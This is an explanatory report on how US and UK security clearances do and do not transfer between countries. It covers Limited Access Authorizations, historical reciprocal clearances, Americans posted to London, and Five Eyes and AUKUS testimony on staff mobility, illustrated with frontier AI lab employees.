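How long an assurance lasts depends on what it is for. One given for a visit covers only that visit. The governments have agreed that approval for recurring visits can last as long as the contract that requires them, subject to a yearly review. A change of employer can end it sooner, because DCSA accepts a visit request only from the company that employs the visitor. An American who changes jobs therefore needs her new employer to submit another request, even if her clearance is still valid.

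## What can a British or other non-American employee see at a US headquarters?

Suppose a British researcher with DV leaves a government laboratory in England to join a frontier lab in San Francisco. Only US citizens can hold a US clearance, so his new employer cannot sponsor him for one. His DV will also lapse once his old employer reports that he has left, so he may soon have no clearance in either country.

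Much of the researcher's work is unaffected, because the lab can show him its own model weights and research code as long as export rules allow it. Limits on sharing government information may apply even when it is unclassified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements*, a cleared contractor may share non-public government information with a foreign person only as its contract specifies. If the contract has no such terms, the contractor may not share the information at all. Read literally, this rule could keep the researcher out of an unclassified briefing that the government had prepared for his own team.

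Export rules are less strict than clearance rules for some foreigners. Giving controlled information to a foreign person counts as an export even if both people work in the same office in California. But US arms export rules treat a permanent resident (green card holder) as a US person, so an employer can show them unclassified technical data without a licence. The Industrial Security Letter's *International Issues*, a mid-1990s bulletin for cleared contractors, explained that this status does not make them eligible for a clearance.

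| Person at the US site | Unclassified export-controlled data | US classified information |
|---|---|---|
| British visitor from a cleared UK employer | Needs a licence, an exemption or an approved visit | What the US releases for that visit, on a British assurance |
| British employee on a work visa | Needs a licence or an exemption | Only under a Limited Access Authorization, up to Secret |
| British employee with a green card | No licence needed | Only under a Limited Access Authorization, up to Secret |
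| Employee with both British and US citizenship | No licence needed | Eligible for an ordinary US clearance |

### The Limited Access Authorization

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for one programme. It is not a clearance, and the US grants it sparingly. The Code of Federal Regulations tells contractors to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access, although job-discrimination law limits how they can do this. An LAA is for "rare circumstances" in which all of the following are true:

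- The person has unique or unusual skills or expertise.
- A specific US government contract urgently needs those skills and involves access to specified classified information.
- No US citizen who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available.
- A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract approves.

A frontier lab could probably make a good case that its researchers have unusual skills. Showing that no American is available would be harder, because the lab also employs many Americans, and the test includes Americans who could get a clearance as well as those who already have one.

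DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* sets out the application process:

1. The company obtains a written decision from a US disclosure official that the information can go to the researcher, or an export licence approved by the State Department. The LAA cannot take the place of either.
2. The official responsible for the contract endorses the application form.
3. The company sends DCSA the form, proof of the researcher's citizenship, the disclosure decision or licence, and his foreign clearance certificate if he has one.
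4. If DCSA approves the application, the researcher fills in the same long questionnaire that Americans complete for a clearance, and the company requests an investigation.
5. Before DCSA grants the LAA, the company must also give it an approved plan for controlling what he can reach.

An LAA requires the same investigation that Americans undergo for Top Secret, although it gives access no higher than Secret. If the researcher has lived outside the US in the past ten years, he may have to complete extra forms for those countries. His DV certificate can support the application, but DCSA's guidance doesn't provide for a shorter investigation for people who have one.

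While the investigation is under way, a non-American employee can't see anything classified. The US can give temporary access at this stage only to its own citizens.

### What an LAA leaves out

Even after this process, several kinds of information remain off limits:

- Top Secret information.
- Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, the two categories that US atomic energy law uses mainly for nuclear weapons information.
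- Communications security information, such as details of how the government encrypts its messages.
- Intelligence information.
- NATO information, which has a separate route.
- Anything that the US has not cleared for release to the employee's own country, or that it has barred from foreign disclosure even in part.
- Classified or confidential information that a third government gave to the US.

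The Code of Federal Regulations bars all access to a third government's information, but DCSA allows access if the government that supplied it consents in writing. DCSA's wording covers any government other than the US, so the British researcher might need Britain's written consent to read classified British information in San Francisco. A Canadian colleague would need it too, even with a green card, because the Industrial Security Letter states that permanent residents from a third country still count as third-country nationals when a contractor handles another government's information.

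The LAA ends when the programme does. If the researcher looks at classified material outside the LAA's scope before then, DCSA treats this as a compromise of classified information, even if he has legitimately seen similar material.

An LAA also cannot be used for a posting abroad. DCSA prohibits companies from assigning foreign employees, including those who intend to become US citizens, outside the United States on programmes that will involve classified access. The lab therefore could not send the researcher to its London office to continue the same secret project, even though the UK gave him DV.

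Some people, such as engineers who repair cooling equipment, might need to enter a secure area but not read anything classified there. In that case, the company sends a request to the government office responsible for the contract instead of applying for an LAA.

### Plans for controlling access

Before DCSA grants an LAA, it wants to see a Technology Control Plan, which sets out how the company will keep a foreign employee or visitor away from information they aren't authorised to receive. According to the Industrial Security Letter, a detailed plan includes special briefings, non-disclosure statements and stricter access controls. Companies normally used one for a visitor who stayed longer than 30 days, and could write a single plan for a whole site and refer to it each time.

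A company may need such a plan even if none of its foreign staff does classified work. Under the same guidance, every cleared contractor needed procedures to keep non-citizens away from classified information. If the government's inspector found these inadequate, the company had to produce a detailed plan. This could be a considerable burden for an AI lab, since a team working on a classified contract may sit among many colleagues from other countries.

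These controls protect the government's information, not the company's. The letter told contractors that they generally did not have to report a foreign visitor who broke the rules protecting company secrets. If a visitor copied the lab's unclassified model weights, the lab would have strong reasons to call the police, but these controls would not normally require it to tell the government.

### Why a visitor has an easier route than an employee

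The engineer from Bristol who visited a company in Virginia needed no LAA, because the British government confirmed her SC clearance. Nobody had to prove that her skills were unique or that no American could attend instead. If the Virginia company hired her, she could no longer use this route and would need an LAA to discuss the same radar with the same people.

The company couldn't avoid the problem by calling its new employee a visitor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors can't use visit approvals to employ foreign nationals who need export-controlled information, and must get an export authorization instead.

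A long assignment is possible only if the engineer keeps her British job and a contract or an agreement between governments makes her presence essential. The Industrial Security Letter gives the example of someone stationed at a site to monitor a contract. A lab's wish to move a colleague from London to San Francisco for a year would not be enough. The lab could still move her, subject to immigration and export rules, but the transfer would not give her access to classified information.

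The different treatment probably has more to do with which government is responsible for the person than with the quality of British vetting. While the engineer is visiting, her British sponsor is still responsible for her clearance, and Britain has promised to protect what she learns. When she moves to an American payroll, she no longer has that sponsor or represents a government that has made such a promise.

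### Intelligence and NATO information

SCI is even harder for a non-citizen to access, because an LAA does not cover intelligence information. Intelligence Community Directive 704, which sets the personnel standards for SCI, requires US citizenship, though the head of an intelligence agency can make an exception if there is a compelling need. A lab should therefore not plan on having a British employee read American intelligence, even if he held a high clearance in the UK.

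The Code of Federal Regulations also leaves each agency free to give anyone it chooses access to its own classified information outside the system for contractors, as long as it follows the executive orders on classified information and the rules on foreign disclosure. An agency that badly wanted the British researcher's advice could use this power to bring him in, but his employer has no right to demand it.

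An employee's clearance from home counts directly at an American company only for NATO information. If the employee is a citizen of a NATO country, DCSA can obtain a NATO clearance certificate from that country's government through the process described earlier. The company must brief the employee, and the access covers only the NATO contract named in the request.

The certificate removes the need for an American investigation or a search for an available American, but it doesn't cover US information. If a NATO project also relies on an American Secret report, the British researcher would need an LAA to read it. If his DV has lapsed, Britain may need to vet him again before issuing the certificate.

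### People with two nationalities

A researcher who is both British and American can hold an ordinary US clearance, including Top Secret. To prove his US citizenship, he can show a US passport (even an expired one), a naturalization certificate or, if he was born in London to an American parent, a consular report of birth. He can prove his citizenship this way even if he has never lived in the United States.

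Investigators will also look at his British ties. Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the US guidelines for deciding on clearances, does not disqualify someone just for having a second nationality. It matters more if he has concealed it or if his conduct suggests that he would put the other country's interests first.

Someone with two foreign nationalities gets no such advantage. A British-French researcher would need an LAA, which covers only information that the US can release to "the country" of his citizenship. The rule is written as if he had just one. Before spending months on an application, a cautious company would ask the disclosure official whether the information could be released to France as well as Britain.

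### When non-citizens could hold US clearances

The US was less strict in the 1980s. *DoD 5220.22-R* (1985), the Department of Defense regulation for officials overseeing contractors, let some non-citizens hold real clearances.

Permanent residents could hold a clearance up to Secret if they intended to become citizens as soon as they were eligible. They went through a full background investigation, normally covering 15 years, while an American needed only a check of government records for the same level. An official above the contracting officer had to approve the request. The clearance ended if the person left the job or spent more than 90 consecutive days abroad. In exceptional cases, a permanent resident could get access to information about nuclear weapon design, which people with an LAA cannot now get.

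The regulation also provided for "reciprocal clearances" for citizens of countries that had signed a reciprocal industrial security agreement with the Department of Defense. The US negotiated these agreements only with countries whose security laws and procedures were substantially equivalent to its own, and it relied partly on their investigations. One use was to clear foreign nationals in senior posts at foreign-owned American companies, such as a British director of a British-owned defence firm in Virginia, when the company needed that person cleared to get its own facility clearance.

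The provisions on reciprocal clearances do not name the countries they covered. Britain was very probably one of them, because its 1984 industrial annex with the US uses the phrase "reciprocal security clearance". Canada probably was too, because the regulation excludes Canadian atomic energy information from what a reciprocally cleared firm or person could see. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how many British or Canadian people, if any, received such clearances.

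Reciprocal clearances had many of the same exclusions as today's LAA. They did not cover American nuclear weapons information, communications security, material that needed special access approval, or NATO information. The position has since reversed, because a British employee can now see NATO secrets on a British certificate but can rarely see American ones.

The underlying agreements applied only to contracts awarded by or for one of the two governments, or to programmes the governments had approved. A purely commercial job at an American company would not have qualified, even if Britain had vetted the person thoroughly.

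The US ended these clearances between late 1986 and the mid-1990s. The Defense Investigative Service's *Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1986), issued that November, still had separate rules for permanent residents, foreign nationals and firms with reciprocal clearances. It also included a definition of the LAA, added since May that year, so the old and new systems overlapped. By the mid-1990s, the Industrial Security Letter to contractors stated that only US citizens could hold a clearance. The manual's successor, the Department of Defense's *DoD 5220.22-M* (2006), lists the LAA under access for non-citizens and has no heading for reciprocal personal clearances.

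### Does the citizenship rule waste people whom Britain has already vetted?

The 1985 regulation explains most clearly why citizenship matters. The Department of Defense presumed that someone who settled permanently in the US had transferred his allegiance there. If he became eligible for citizenship but chose not to become a citizen, that presumption was in doubt, and officials were to interview him about his primary loyalty. The present rule is simpler and harsher, because a permanent resident no longer has the chance to show that his loyalty has changed.

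A second reason is that the US wants to control what other countries learn. It treats giving a secret to a British citizen much like giving it to Britain, so an LAA covers only information that Britain could receive. American investigators also cannot easily check the background of someone who has lived mostly abroad.

However, the US already trusts British vetting in other settings. It admits British visitors to classified meetings when the British government confirms their clearance, and it lets SC holders at approved British companies handle American defence equipment. The researcher in San Francisco has already been through DV, so it seems wasteful to treat him as if he had never been vetted because he has changed employers.

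The complaint is fair but weaker than it seems, for two reasons. First, DV is a judgement about whether Britain can trust someone with British secrets, so it doesn't show what he would do if British and American interests conflicted. Second, the judgement is made at one time, and once he leaves his cleared job, no British sponsor has a duty to report new problems. A visitor's assurance doesn't have this second weakness, because her clearance is current and her employer is still responsible for her.

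The complaint is stronger against the conditions for an LAA. By the time DCSA considers an application, the US has already decided that the information can go to a British citizen. Requiring the company to show that no American is available limits how many people know the secret, but has little to do with whether this particular person can be trusted. The complaint also applies to the investigation. When Americans have lived abroad, the US sometimes relies on assurances from the countries where they lived. It could presumably give similar weight to a recent DV and focus its own checks on the years since, without giving non-citizens full clearances.

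## What can an American employee see in a London office?

An American with a US clearance can still use US classified information while living in London, but rarely in her company's own office. When deciding who can see British classified information, the UK gives less weight to citizenship than the United States does for its own, and more weight to how long a person has lived in the country. She doesn't need a clearance for ordinary company work in either country, but export rules still apply.

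### American secrets abroad

The Code of Federal Regulations lets an employee of an American contractor see classified information abroad for a specified classified contract with the US government, NATO or a foreign government. Only US citizens can take these assignments. Before they leave, their company must brief them on how to handle, disclose and store classified information overseas.

The US government keeps custody of the secret material she needs. She may store it only in a place under US government control, such as the embassy, a consulate or a military base. She can't use a safe in the lab's London office. The US agency that hosts her can lend her a secure container on its own premises if its senior security official agrees in writing.

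She can sometimes take material out of the building for a while, if a US government contract makes this necessary or she has an approved export authorization:

1. A US security official at the embassy or base checks that the company has an export authorization, or other written US approval, to have the material.
2. The official confirms that she needs to take it out and briefs her on handling it.
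3. She signs a receipt.
4. She arranges with the US custodian to return it for storage outside working hours.

An engineer could use this procedure to take a Secret report to a meeting at a British defence company and bring it back the same evening. The procedure would be poorly suited to running a project from the London office.

New classified material has to reach the American employee through US government channels, addressed to a US military organisation or another US government body, not to her company. DCSA can authorise a contractor's employee to hand-carry classified material abroad, but the Code of Federal Regulations limits this to material classified Secret or below. She must keep it with her throughout the journey and may not leave it in a hotel safe or a luggage locker.

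For an AI team, computers are probably a bigger obstacle than paper documents. Keeping classified data on a server counts as storing classified information, so the London office couldn't host a server like that for an American employee to use on a US contract. The team would need computing equipment at a site the US government controls.

### When the London subsidiary can hold American secrets

A British subsidiary may hold US classified information if the US has transferred it to the British government through official channels, with an export authorization or other written approval.

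A US parent company may send an American employee to its London subsidiary on a visit authorization to work on a British government contract. Once classified material is in the London office, British law governs her access to it, and the subsidiary, not the parent, gives it to her. She might therefore need British approval to read a report in London that she read in California a month earlier.

The parent might also want its subsidiary to do part of a classified American contract. The rules for subcontracts make no exception for a foreign company with an American owner, so the parent apparently has to treat its subsidiary as a foreign contractor. It must ask for British confirmation of the subsidiary's facility clearance and put security clauses in the subcontract. Under the standard clauses, the subsidiary may give classified material only to cleared people who need it for the contract,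 and must report any loss to the British authorities.

One of these clauses requires the recipient to re-mark American material with its own government's equivalent classification, which seems to conflict with British guidance. The UK Government's 2020 guide tells British organisations not to put a UK classification on a partner's material unless they have added British secrets to it. A company would do well to settle this with both authorities before the first document arrives.

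British criminal law also protects the material. According to the guide, it is an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state.

The storage ban would apply to a London branch as well as to a subsidiary. Although a branch is legally the same company as its American head office, the ban covers every location abroad that the US government does not control.

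### Why the London office needs its own facility clearance

A London office can't use its American parent's facility clearance, because each government clears only the companies under its authority. The UK government's *UK Estonia Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2024), for example, limits a facility clearance to a contractor "under its jurisdiction". The UK-US agreements may use different words, but the British guide applies the same principle to all international work. The office can therefore hold a partner's secrets only if the British government has cleared its premises.

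A contract also has to require the clearance. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Equipment and Support Principal Security Advisor* (2024), the contract must involve holding material classified at SECRET or above, or at a foreign partner's Confidential level or above.

American ownership can also make List X status harder to get. Under the UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities*, at least half of a List X company's directors must be British nationals, while the government considers the company and for as long as it keeps its status. A London subsidiary with three American executives and one British manager as its directors would have to change its board. Officials also examine who owns the company and whether non-British directors could exert foreign control over it. American ownership presumably doesn't rule a company out, since the 1984 industrial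 annex provides for classified work by American-owned firms in Britain.

A company may not need a facility clearance if its staff will work with secrets only at government sites. Britain has a separate accreditation, Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), that lets a company apply to have its own staff vetted, according to the UK government's 2021 vetting guidance. A company still needs a business case to get IPSA.

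### Who can clear an American to see British secrets?

A person's own country usually vets them for international classified work, although the country where they are working occasionally does so. An American in London would therefore normally rely on her US clearance and an assurance from the US government.

Britain can also vet her itself. For the British government's own classified contracts, the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) leaves the decision to the department that requires the clearance. The NATO-only rule for non-British staff, described earlier, doesn't apply to these contracts. UKSV still referred clearance holders to the 2018 policy in February 2026.

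A newcomer's main difficulty is residence. Vetting relies on checks of British police, MI5 and, for SC and DV, credit records, which may contain almost nothing about someone who has just arrived. The Cabinet Office expects between three and ten years' residence in the UK, depending on the level, presumably with the longest period for DV. *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, puts the SC requirement at five continuous years immediately before the application. A job board is a weak source, but the government uses the same figure for non-British staff on NATO contracts.

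An American who has lived in London for six years may be able to get UK Security Check (SC) clearance, but a Briton would not get a US clearance just by living in San Francisco, however long they stayed.

The Cabinet Office says that too little time in the UK is "not necessarily a bar", and that decision makers must consider which checks they can make and what information they have. An American who already holds a Top Secret clearance probably has the best case for an exception, because the US has investigated the years that British records don't cover. But the policy doesn't require a department to accept American vetting in place of UK residence, and a department in a hurry may prefer someone who already meets the usual standard.

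A new arrival who has passed only the BPSS, the pre-employment check, could still get very limited access. For the check, she may have to provide a police certificate from the United States, and her employer must verify any periods abroad that add up to six months or more in the past three years. The UK Government's guidance on vetting levels then allows "exceptional supervised access" to British SECRET material if the security team authorises it in writing. This might be enough for an urgent meeting, but not for a two-year project, and it doesn't cover secrets Britain has received from other countries.

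### What a British clearance would still not let her see

An American employee cannot see some British information, whatever clearance she holds. The Ministry of Defence told Parliament that the marking "UK Eyes Only" is meant to limit access to UK nationals (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*). She may be unable to follow much of a project that relies heavily on papers with this marking.

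She would also usually need France's written consent to read a French SECRET report. According to the British guide, partners are likely to let only people whose sole nationality is British or the partner's own see their TOP SECRET material. That restriction would exclude an American even if she had DV.

Some government jobs are also closed to her. The UK government's *Civil Service Nationality Rules* reserve some posts for UK nationals, and some of those posts have further nationality or residence requirements. There are relatively few such posts now, according to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* (updated in October 2025). The rules cover civil service jobs, so they don't prevent a private lab from employing an American on a government contract, though they might stop her from later joining the department that awarded the contract.

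Applicants may soon find out earlier whether they are eligible. The Civil Service People Function's *New recruitment guidance* says the government is updating its vetting policies so that recruiters check nationality and residence at the start.

### What happens to her US clearance while she is away?

Living in London doesn't by itself end a US clearance, but the reporting duties continue. The Code of Federal Regulations requires cleared employees and their companies to report events that may affect the employees' eligibility. Since at least August 2022, contractors under the Department of Defense have also had to report foreign travel, which presumably includes a weekend trip to Paris by an American living in London.

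She must also report suspicious contacts, including attempts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to get classified information from her. She may have to report a British colleague who keeps asking about her American project, even if he has DV. If her company learns something that casts doubt on her reliability, it must tell the US government, even after she has left.

If Britain has also given her SC clearance, she must report changes in her circumstances, including a new partner or a change of nationality, to UKSV separately from any report she makes to the US government.

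When an American employee returns from London, how easily she can resume classified work depends largely on which company employed her while she was there. Staying on the American payroll is safer, because moving to the British subsidiary's payroll could count as a break in employment.

The traditional limit for such a break is two years, after which a returning employee should expect a new investigation. The US has been revising its vetting rules, so the company should ask DCSA for the current limit before it sets the length of the posting. A new investigation could be slow because it would have to cover the employee's time in Britain.

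### An American with Top Secret eligibility moves to London for two years

Suppose an American engineer works on a Top Secret US contract at a lab's headquarters. In January 2027 the lab sends her to its London subsidiary for two years and keeps her on the American payroll. The subsidiary has a British facility clearance and a SECRET contract with the Ministry of Defence, and she will spend half her time on that contract.

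| Material | Where she can see it | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's unclassified code and model weights | The London office | Permission under export rules for the lab to send them there |
| US Top Secret papers for her American contract | A site under US government control | Continued work on that contract, and space at the site |
| A US Secret report that the US has transferred to Britain for the subsidiary's contract | The subsidiary's cleared premises | British approval and a need to know |
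| British SECRET papers for the same contract | The subsidiary's cleared premises | A US assurance and British approval, or SC |
| British papers marked "UK Eyes Only" | Nowhere | British nationality |

The employee starts with the American contract, because her access depends on whether a US government body in Britain has room and is willing to host her. If none will host her, she has to stop that part of her work, even though her clearance is still valid. She can't bring the papers over herself, because they are Top Secret.

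For the British contract, her American employer sends a visit request through DCSA, as it would for a short meeting. Each request can cover at most 364 days, so two in a row would fall a few days short of two years. The company would need to file a third or bring her home slightly early.

She will need a separate visit request if the project team later meets at a naval base. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Equipment and Support Principal Security Advisor* (2025) lists Royal Navy sites among those for which the ministry's visits office processes foreign nationals' requests.

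The subsidiary could try to get her SC instead, so that she doesn't depend on visit requests. SC usually requires five years of recent UK residence, but she will have none in January 2027 and only two years when she leaves in January 2029. The subsidiary would therefore need the Ministry of Defence to make an exception, and DV would be even harder to get.

A year into the posting, the subsidiary offers to hire her directly. Her work would be the same if she accepted, but she was given access to the British contract at her American employer's request, so that access would no longer have a sound basis. The US would not certify an active clearance for someone without a cleared American employer, so she would probably need SC to keep working on the contract. She would also lose access to her US contract.

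If she declines the offer and goes home on schedule, her company can restore any access it has ended, provided she still meets the conditions. If she accepts it and returns in January 2029, the break will have lasted about a year, within the traditional two-year limit. If she stays in London until 2031, she should expect to be vetted again before she can return to Top Secret work.

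## Do Five Eyes and AUKUS make clearances portable?

Neither Five Eyes nor AUKUS lets someone use a clearance from one country in another as if it had been issued there. The Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share a lot of intelligence, and some of their officials work inside each other's agencies. AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, the UK and the US, also needs company engineers to move between countries. In the five years since announcing it, the three governments have made it much easier to send equipment between the countries than to send the people who know how it works.

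### What the Five Eyes agreed about people

The Five Eyes began with signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting and decoding foreign communications. On 5 March 1946, the American and British boards in charge of this work signed an agreement to exchange almost everything they produced. The agreement, now known as UKUSA, stayed secret until the two governments released it in 2010.

Under the agreement, the American board approved American recipients and the British board approved British ones, following identical security regulations that the boards wrote together. A recipient from a third country needed approval from both boards. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but they did not count as third countries either, and a 1956 revision named them as collaborating countries.

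This took a good deal of trust, because neither side checked the other's readers individually. The two countries exchanged intelligence, which their readers received at home. An American analyst had access because the American board had approved him, and moving to London would not have made him a British recipient.

Readers also had to need the intelligence for their work and to receive a formal security briefing, called indoctrination, before seeing any of it. Under the 1956 rules, people who knew enough to do serious damage if an enemy captured and questioned them were not to take on hazardous duties.

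Under the 1946 agreement, neither side could pass the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless it told the other side and got its consent in each case. This does not exclude a contractor who handles intercepts on a government's behalf, but it would restrict sharing intercepted material about a foreign rival's models with an AI lab that wanted to use it commercially.

### Officials who work inside a partner's agency

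In a secondment, one government places an official in another's agency, often for a year or more, where she does much the same work as the staff around her. Her own government still employs her and vouches for her clearance. The host decides what she can see, so she may have to leave the room when colleagues discuss information the host will not release to her government.

AUKUS has added to these postings. Vice Admiral Sir Chris Gardner told MPs in December 2025 that he had staff in the United States, in the Australian Submarine Agency and at the HMAS Stirling naval base near Perth. He also had Australians working in his agency in Britain, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

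Company employees rarely get this kind of access, probably because a government has much less control over them than over its own officials. It can recall an official, discipline her and tell her what she may pass on when she returns. An engineer works for a company that may be bidding against the host country's own firms. Industry can also take part by hosting government staff. The trade association ADS told MPs that Australian government staff were working inside British companies.

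Naval nuclear propulsion is a partial exception. Steve Carlier, the president of Rolls-Royce Submarines, told the House of Commons Defence Committee's AUKUS inquiry that the 1958 agreement on nuclear defence lets British and American companies exchange information directly (*Oral evidence*, 21 October 2025). He said the newer treaty among the three AUKUS countries covers only sharing between governments, and he hoped they would extend it to companies in time.

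### Why AUKUS is the better test

AUKUS has two pillars. Under pillar 1, Australia will buy at least three nuclear-powered submarines from the US, and then Britain and Australia will each build submarines to a new shared design, SSN-AUKUS. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the Prime Minister's special representative on AUKUS, expected the first British boat in the late 2030s and the first Australian one in the very early 2040s, according to the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 19 November. Pillar 2 covers other military technology, including AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons.

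Australia has never operated nuclear submarines, so it has to learn from people who have. Harry Holt, who runs Babcock's nuclear business, told the Defence Committee that Australia was working to have enough engineers to maintain visiting boats by 2027 and its own by 2033. Babcock has offered to train Australian maintenance staff in Britain. Holt did not think the three countries' workforces would ever be fully interchangeable, but he thought lending staff across borders could even out each programme's busy and quiet periods.

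If close allies recognised each other's clearances anywhere, one would expect it in AUKUS, because the partners are three of the Five Eyes, the work will last for decades, and all three governments want the same small group of specialists to succeed.

### What companies told MPs

Sophia Gaston, a researcher at King's College London, said in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 9 September that the lack of "security clearances and mutual recognition of classifications" had "profoundly inhibited" companies from using the new export rules. She said these were everyday obstacles even for a company working with its own branches in the other two AUKUS countries. An AI lab with offices in San Francisco and London would be in a similar position if both offices did classified work.

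The large submarine companies were less worried. Carlier did not think the system was a particular problem at the current scale, though he expected it to become one as more people moved. Rolls-Royce has worked for years with two classification systems, using agreements on which British and American levels correspond and how to handle the documents. Carlier expected to do the same with Australia. Holt called the differences an "irritant" that would grow.

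Calvin Bailey, an MP on the committee who had worked inside a Five Eyes organisation, thought Carlier was not ambitious enough. He wanted all three countries to handle secrets in the same way and use the same terms for them. With that in place, a security officer in Adelaide would know how to store a British document, but she would still need to find out whether Australia accepted the vetting of the British engineer who brought it.

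Gaston and Carlier can both be right, because Rolls-Royce is unusual in having decades of practice handling American secrets and a treaty that covers its main product. Bailey pointed out that AUKUS was meant to bring in companies without that history, and warned against judging their experience by Rolls-Royce's. A frontier lab would also lack that history.

Some people struggle to get a UK clearance in the first place, and recognition abroad would not help them. Andrew Kinniburgh, the head of the manufacturers' group Make UK Defence, said that the Ministry of Defence had stopped companies from clearing the staff of other organisations. The ministry now had to sponsor those people itself, which he called a "massive bottleneck". Many AUKUS discussions are classified, so a small firm with no cleared staff can't join them. Michelle Scrogham, the MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its submarines,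 said that constituents had lost jobs because their clearances did not come through in time.

Steve Timms, who runs BAE Systems' submarine business, gave a more encouraging account of vetting for the company's own recruits. He said progress had been good because vetting capacity had grown with demand, but he worried that other programmes might draw that capacity away.

Even people who are already cleared can face delays. ADS, which represents 1,500 companies that would gain from quicker clearances, complained in written evidence about how slowly the three countries share them. It was complaining about the speed of the existing channel rather than asking for a new one. It suggested learning from the F-35 fighter and the Global Combat Air Programme, a joint fighter project with Japan and Italy, which it said had dealt with such barriers before, but it did not explain how.

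Pillar 2 is the part of AUKUS closest to the work of an AI lab. Matthew Evans of the technology trade association techUK told the Defence Committee that it had produced a number of test projects but only two innovation challenges, and offered companies very little to bid for. Lovegrove said the governments had cut the list of possible projects to about four areas, which he could not name because he believed they were classified. Because of the bans on speculative vetting, an AI company cannot have its staff cleared now in case one of those areas turns out to be AI.

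### The expert who comes home without a clearance

The Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026), published on 28 April, concluded that barriers to moving staff were holding back cooperation and would cause bottlenecks as the work intensified. The committee counted security clearances among these barriers, along with tax and spouses' difficulty finding work. In its press notice, which Wired-Gov reprinted, it expressed "deep concern" that the government had failed to recognise the barriers' effect.

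Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, told the committee that experts could lose their clearance while supporting an AUKUS partner and then have to apply again. This was costly for the business, but the firm was more worried that the expert could not be "professionally useful" after returning. According to its *Defence and security*, the firm has worked on modernising a submarine dock at Devonport, near Plymouth, and on infrastructure at HMAS Stirling, so it has good reason to send people who know one base to help with the other.

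The British rules described earlier probably explain how this happens. If a consultant spends two years on an Australian project, her firm may have no British contract that requires her to stay cleared. Her clearance may then lapse, and after so long overseas a new sponsor can't simply have it reinstated. She then has to go through vetting again before she can use her rare and useful experience on classified work at home.

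This is a different problem from the one Gaston described. Mott MacDonald's expert has lost her *British* clearance, and Britain could let her keep it without asking the US or Australia to trust British vetting. The committee seems to have seen the distinction, because it asked for a plan to enable "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work. Witnesses also raised visas and classification levels, and the four ideas are easy to confuse.

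| Proposal | What would change for a British engineer sent to a partner country | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| AUKUS visa | She could live and work there more easily, but would see no more secrets | The country she is going to |
| Equivalent classifications | She and her hosts would know how to handle each other's documents | The governments together |
| Continuity of clearance | She would still be cleared when she came home | Mainly Britain |
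| Mutual recognition | Her hosts would treat her SC or DV as their own clearance | The country she is going to |

Continuity looks like the easiest of the four to deliver. Someone would still have to stay responsible for the engineer while she was away, and report an arrest or new debts as a sponsor would. Britain might also need Australian help to check the years she spent there. These are modest demands when the host is a close ally and the engineer is working on a joint programme that Britain wants to succeed.

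### Did the government produce a plan?

The committee gave the government six months. On 8 June, before the formal reply, the minister Dan Jarvis answered an MP who had asked what progress he had made on mutual recognition. Jarvis (2026), in *AUKUS*, repeated that Britain was committed to "full steam ahead" on the partnership. He noted the committee's recommendation and promised a full response in due course, but did not mention any progress.

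The formal reply, the Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026), came out on 9 July, eleven days late. The plan itself was due within six months, by 28 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the government met that deadline.

Ministers had shown little urgency before the report. In December 2025 Luke Pollard, then answering for the Ministry of Defence, told the committee that the immigration system worked for the number of people moving. He saw no immediate need for an AUKUS visa but promised to keep the question under review as the programme grew. The committee's chair objected that the discussion was leaving out families, since many engineers would not accept a move lasting years without them. Pollard called this a fair challenge and said that families already had routes available.

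Two weeks earlier Lovegrove, the Prime Minister's representative on AUKUS, had told the same committee that he was "a big fan" of the visa and thought most people were keen on it. But he had not concentrated on it so far and was not sure how far the idea had got. Since even he did not know, probably nobody senior was pushing it.

### How much depends on Washington?

Gaston thought that all three countries would have to change their positions, but that the US had always been the most conservative about security. She was more pessimistic in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), from a House of Lords inquiry in October, where she said that the US would ultimately make many of the decisions on recognising clearances. She said that progress had been very hard under President Biden, and she was not sure that the political conditions for it existed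 under President Trump or would exist in the next few years.

Gaston is well placed to judge, having worked on AUKUS for four years and spent much of 2025 in Washington. She must be right about American secrets, because Britain cannot oblige the US to show them to anyone. But Britain is also responsible for part of the problem. It could decide alone whether to accept an American's clearance for British secrets, and it could protect the clearances of its own people while they are abroad. Gaston told the Commons committee that Britain had not been "leading the charge" on an AUKUS passport to help industry staff move around.

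British officials have their own reasons for caution. Lovegrove warned that a submarine would be much harder to hide if an adversary learned its acoustic signature, the pattern of sound that identifies it. He wanted the three countries to remain just as rigorous in how they share such information. He also worried about smaller firms, mainly British ones, that struggle to pay for cleared staff and secure communications. He proposed helping those firms meet the standard rather than lowering it.

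Bailey suggested to Lovegrove that sharing information was often harder between Britain and Australia than between Britain and the US. Lovegrove replied that Australia had fewer large defence companies and less experience of this kind of work, but was improving its security quickly. So an AUKUS arrangement would probably change less for a British engineer going to Connecticut than for one going to Adelaide.

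### Why equipment moved faster than people

The three AUKUS governments can reduce barriers between them when they agree, as they have with export controls. The Council on Geostrategy, a British research organisation, told MPs that the US Congress had passed legislation with broad bipartisan support to reduce the barriers that the American arms export rules (ITAR) created for Britain and Australia. In August 2024 the three governments announced the resulting changes. The main one is an exemption in section 126.7 of ITAR, which lets approved companies and other bodies in the three countries send each other many defence items without a separate American licence. Britain issued a matching open licence, and Australia made comparable changes.

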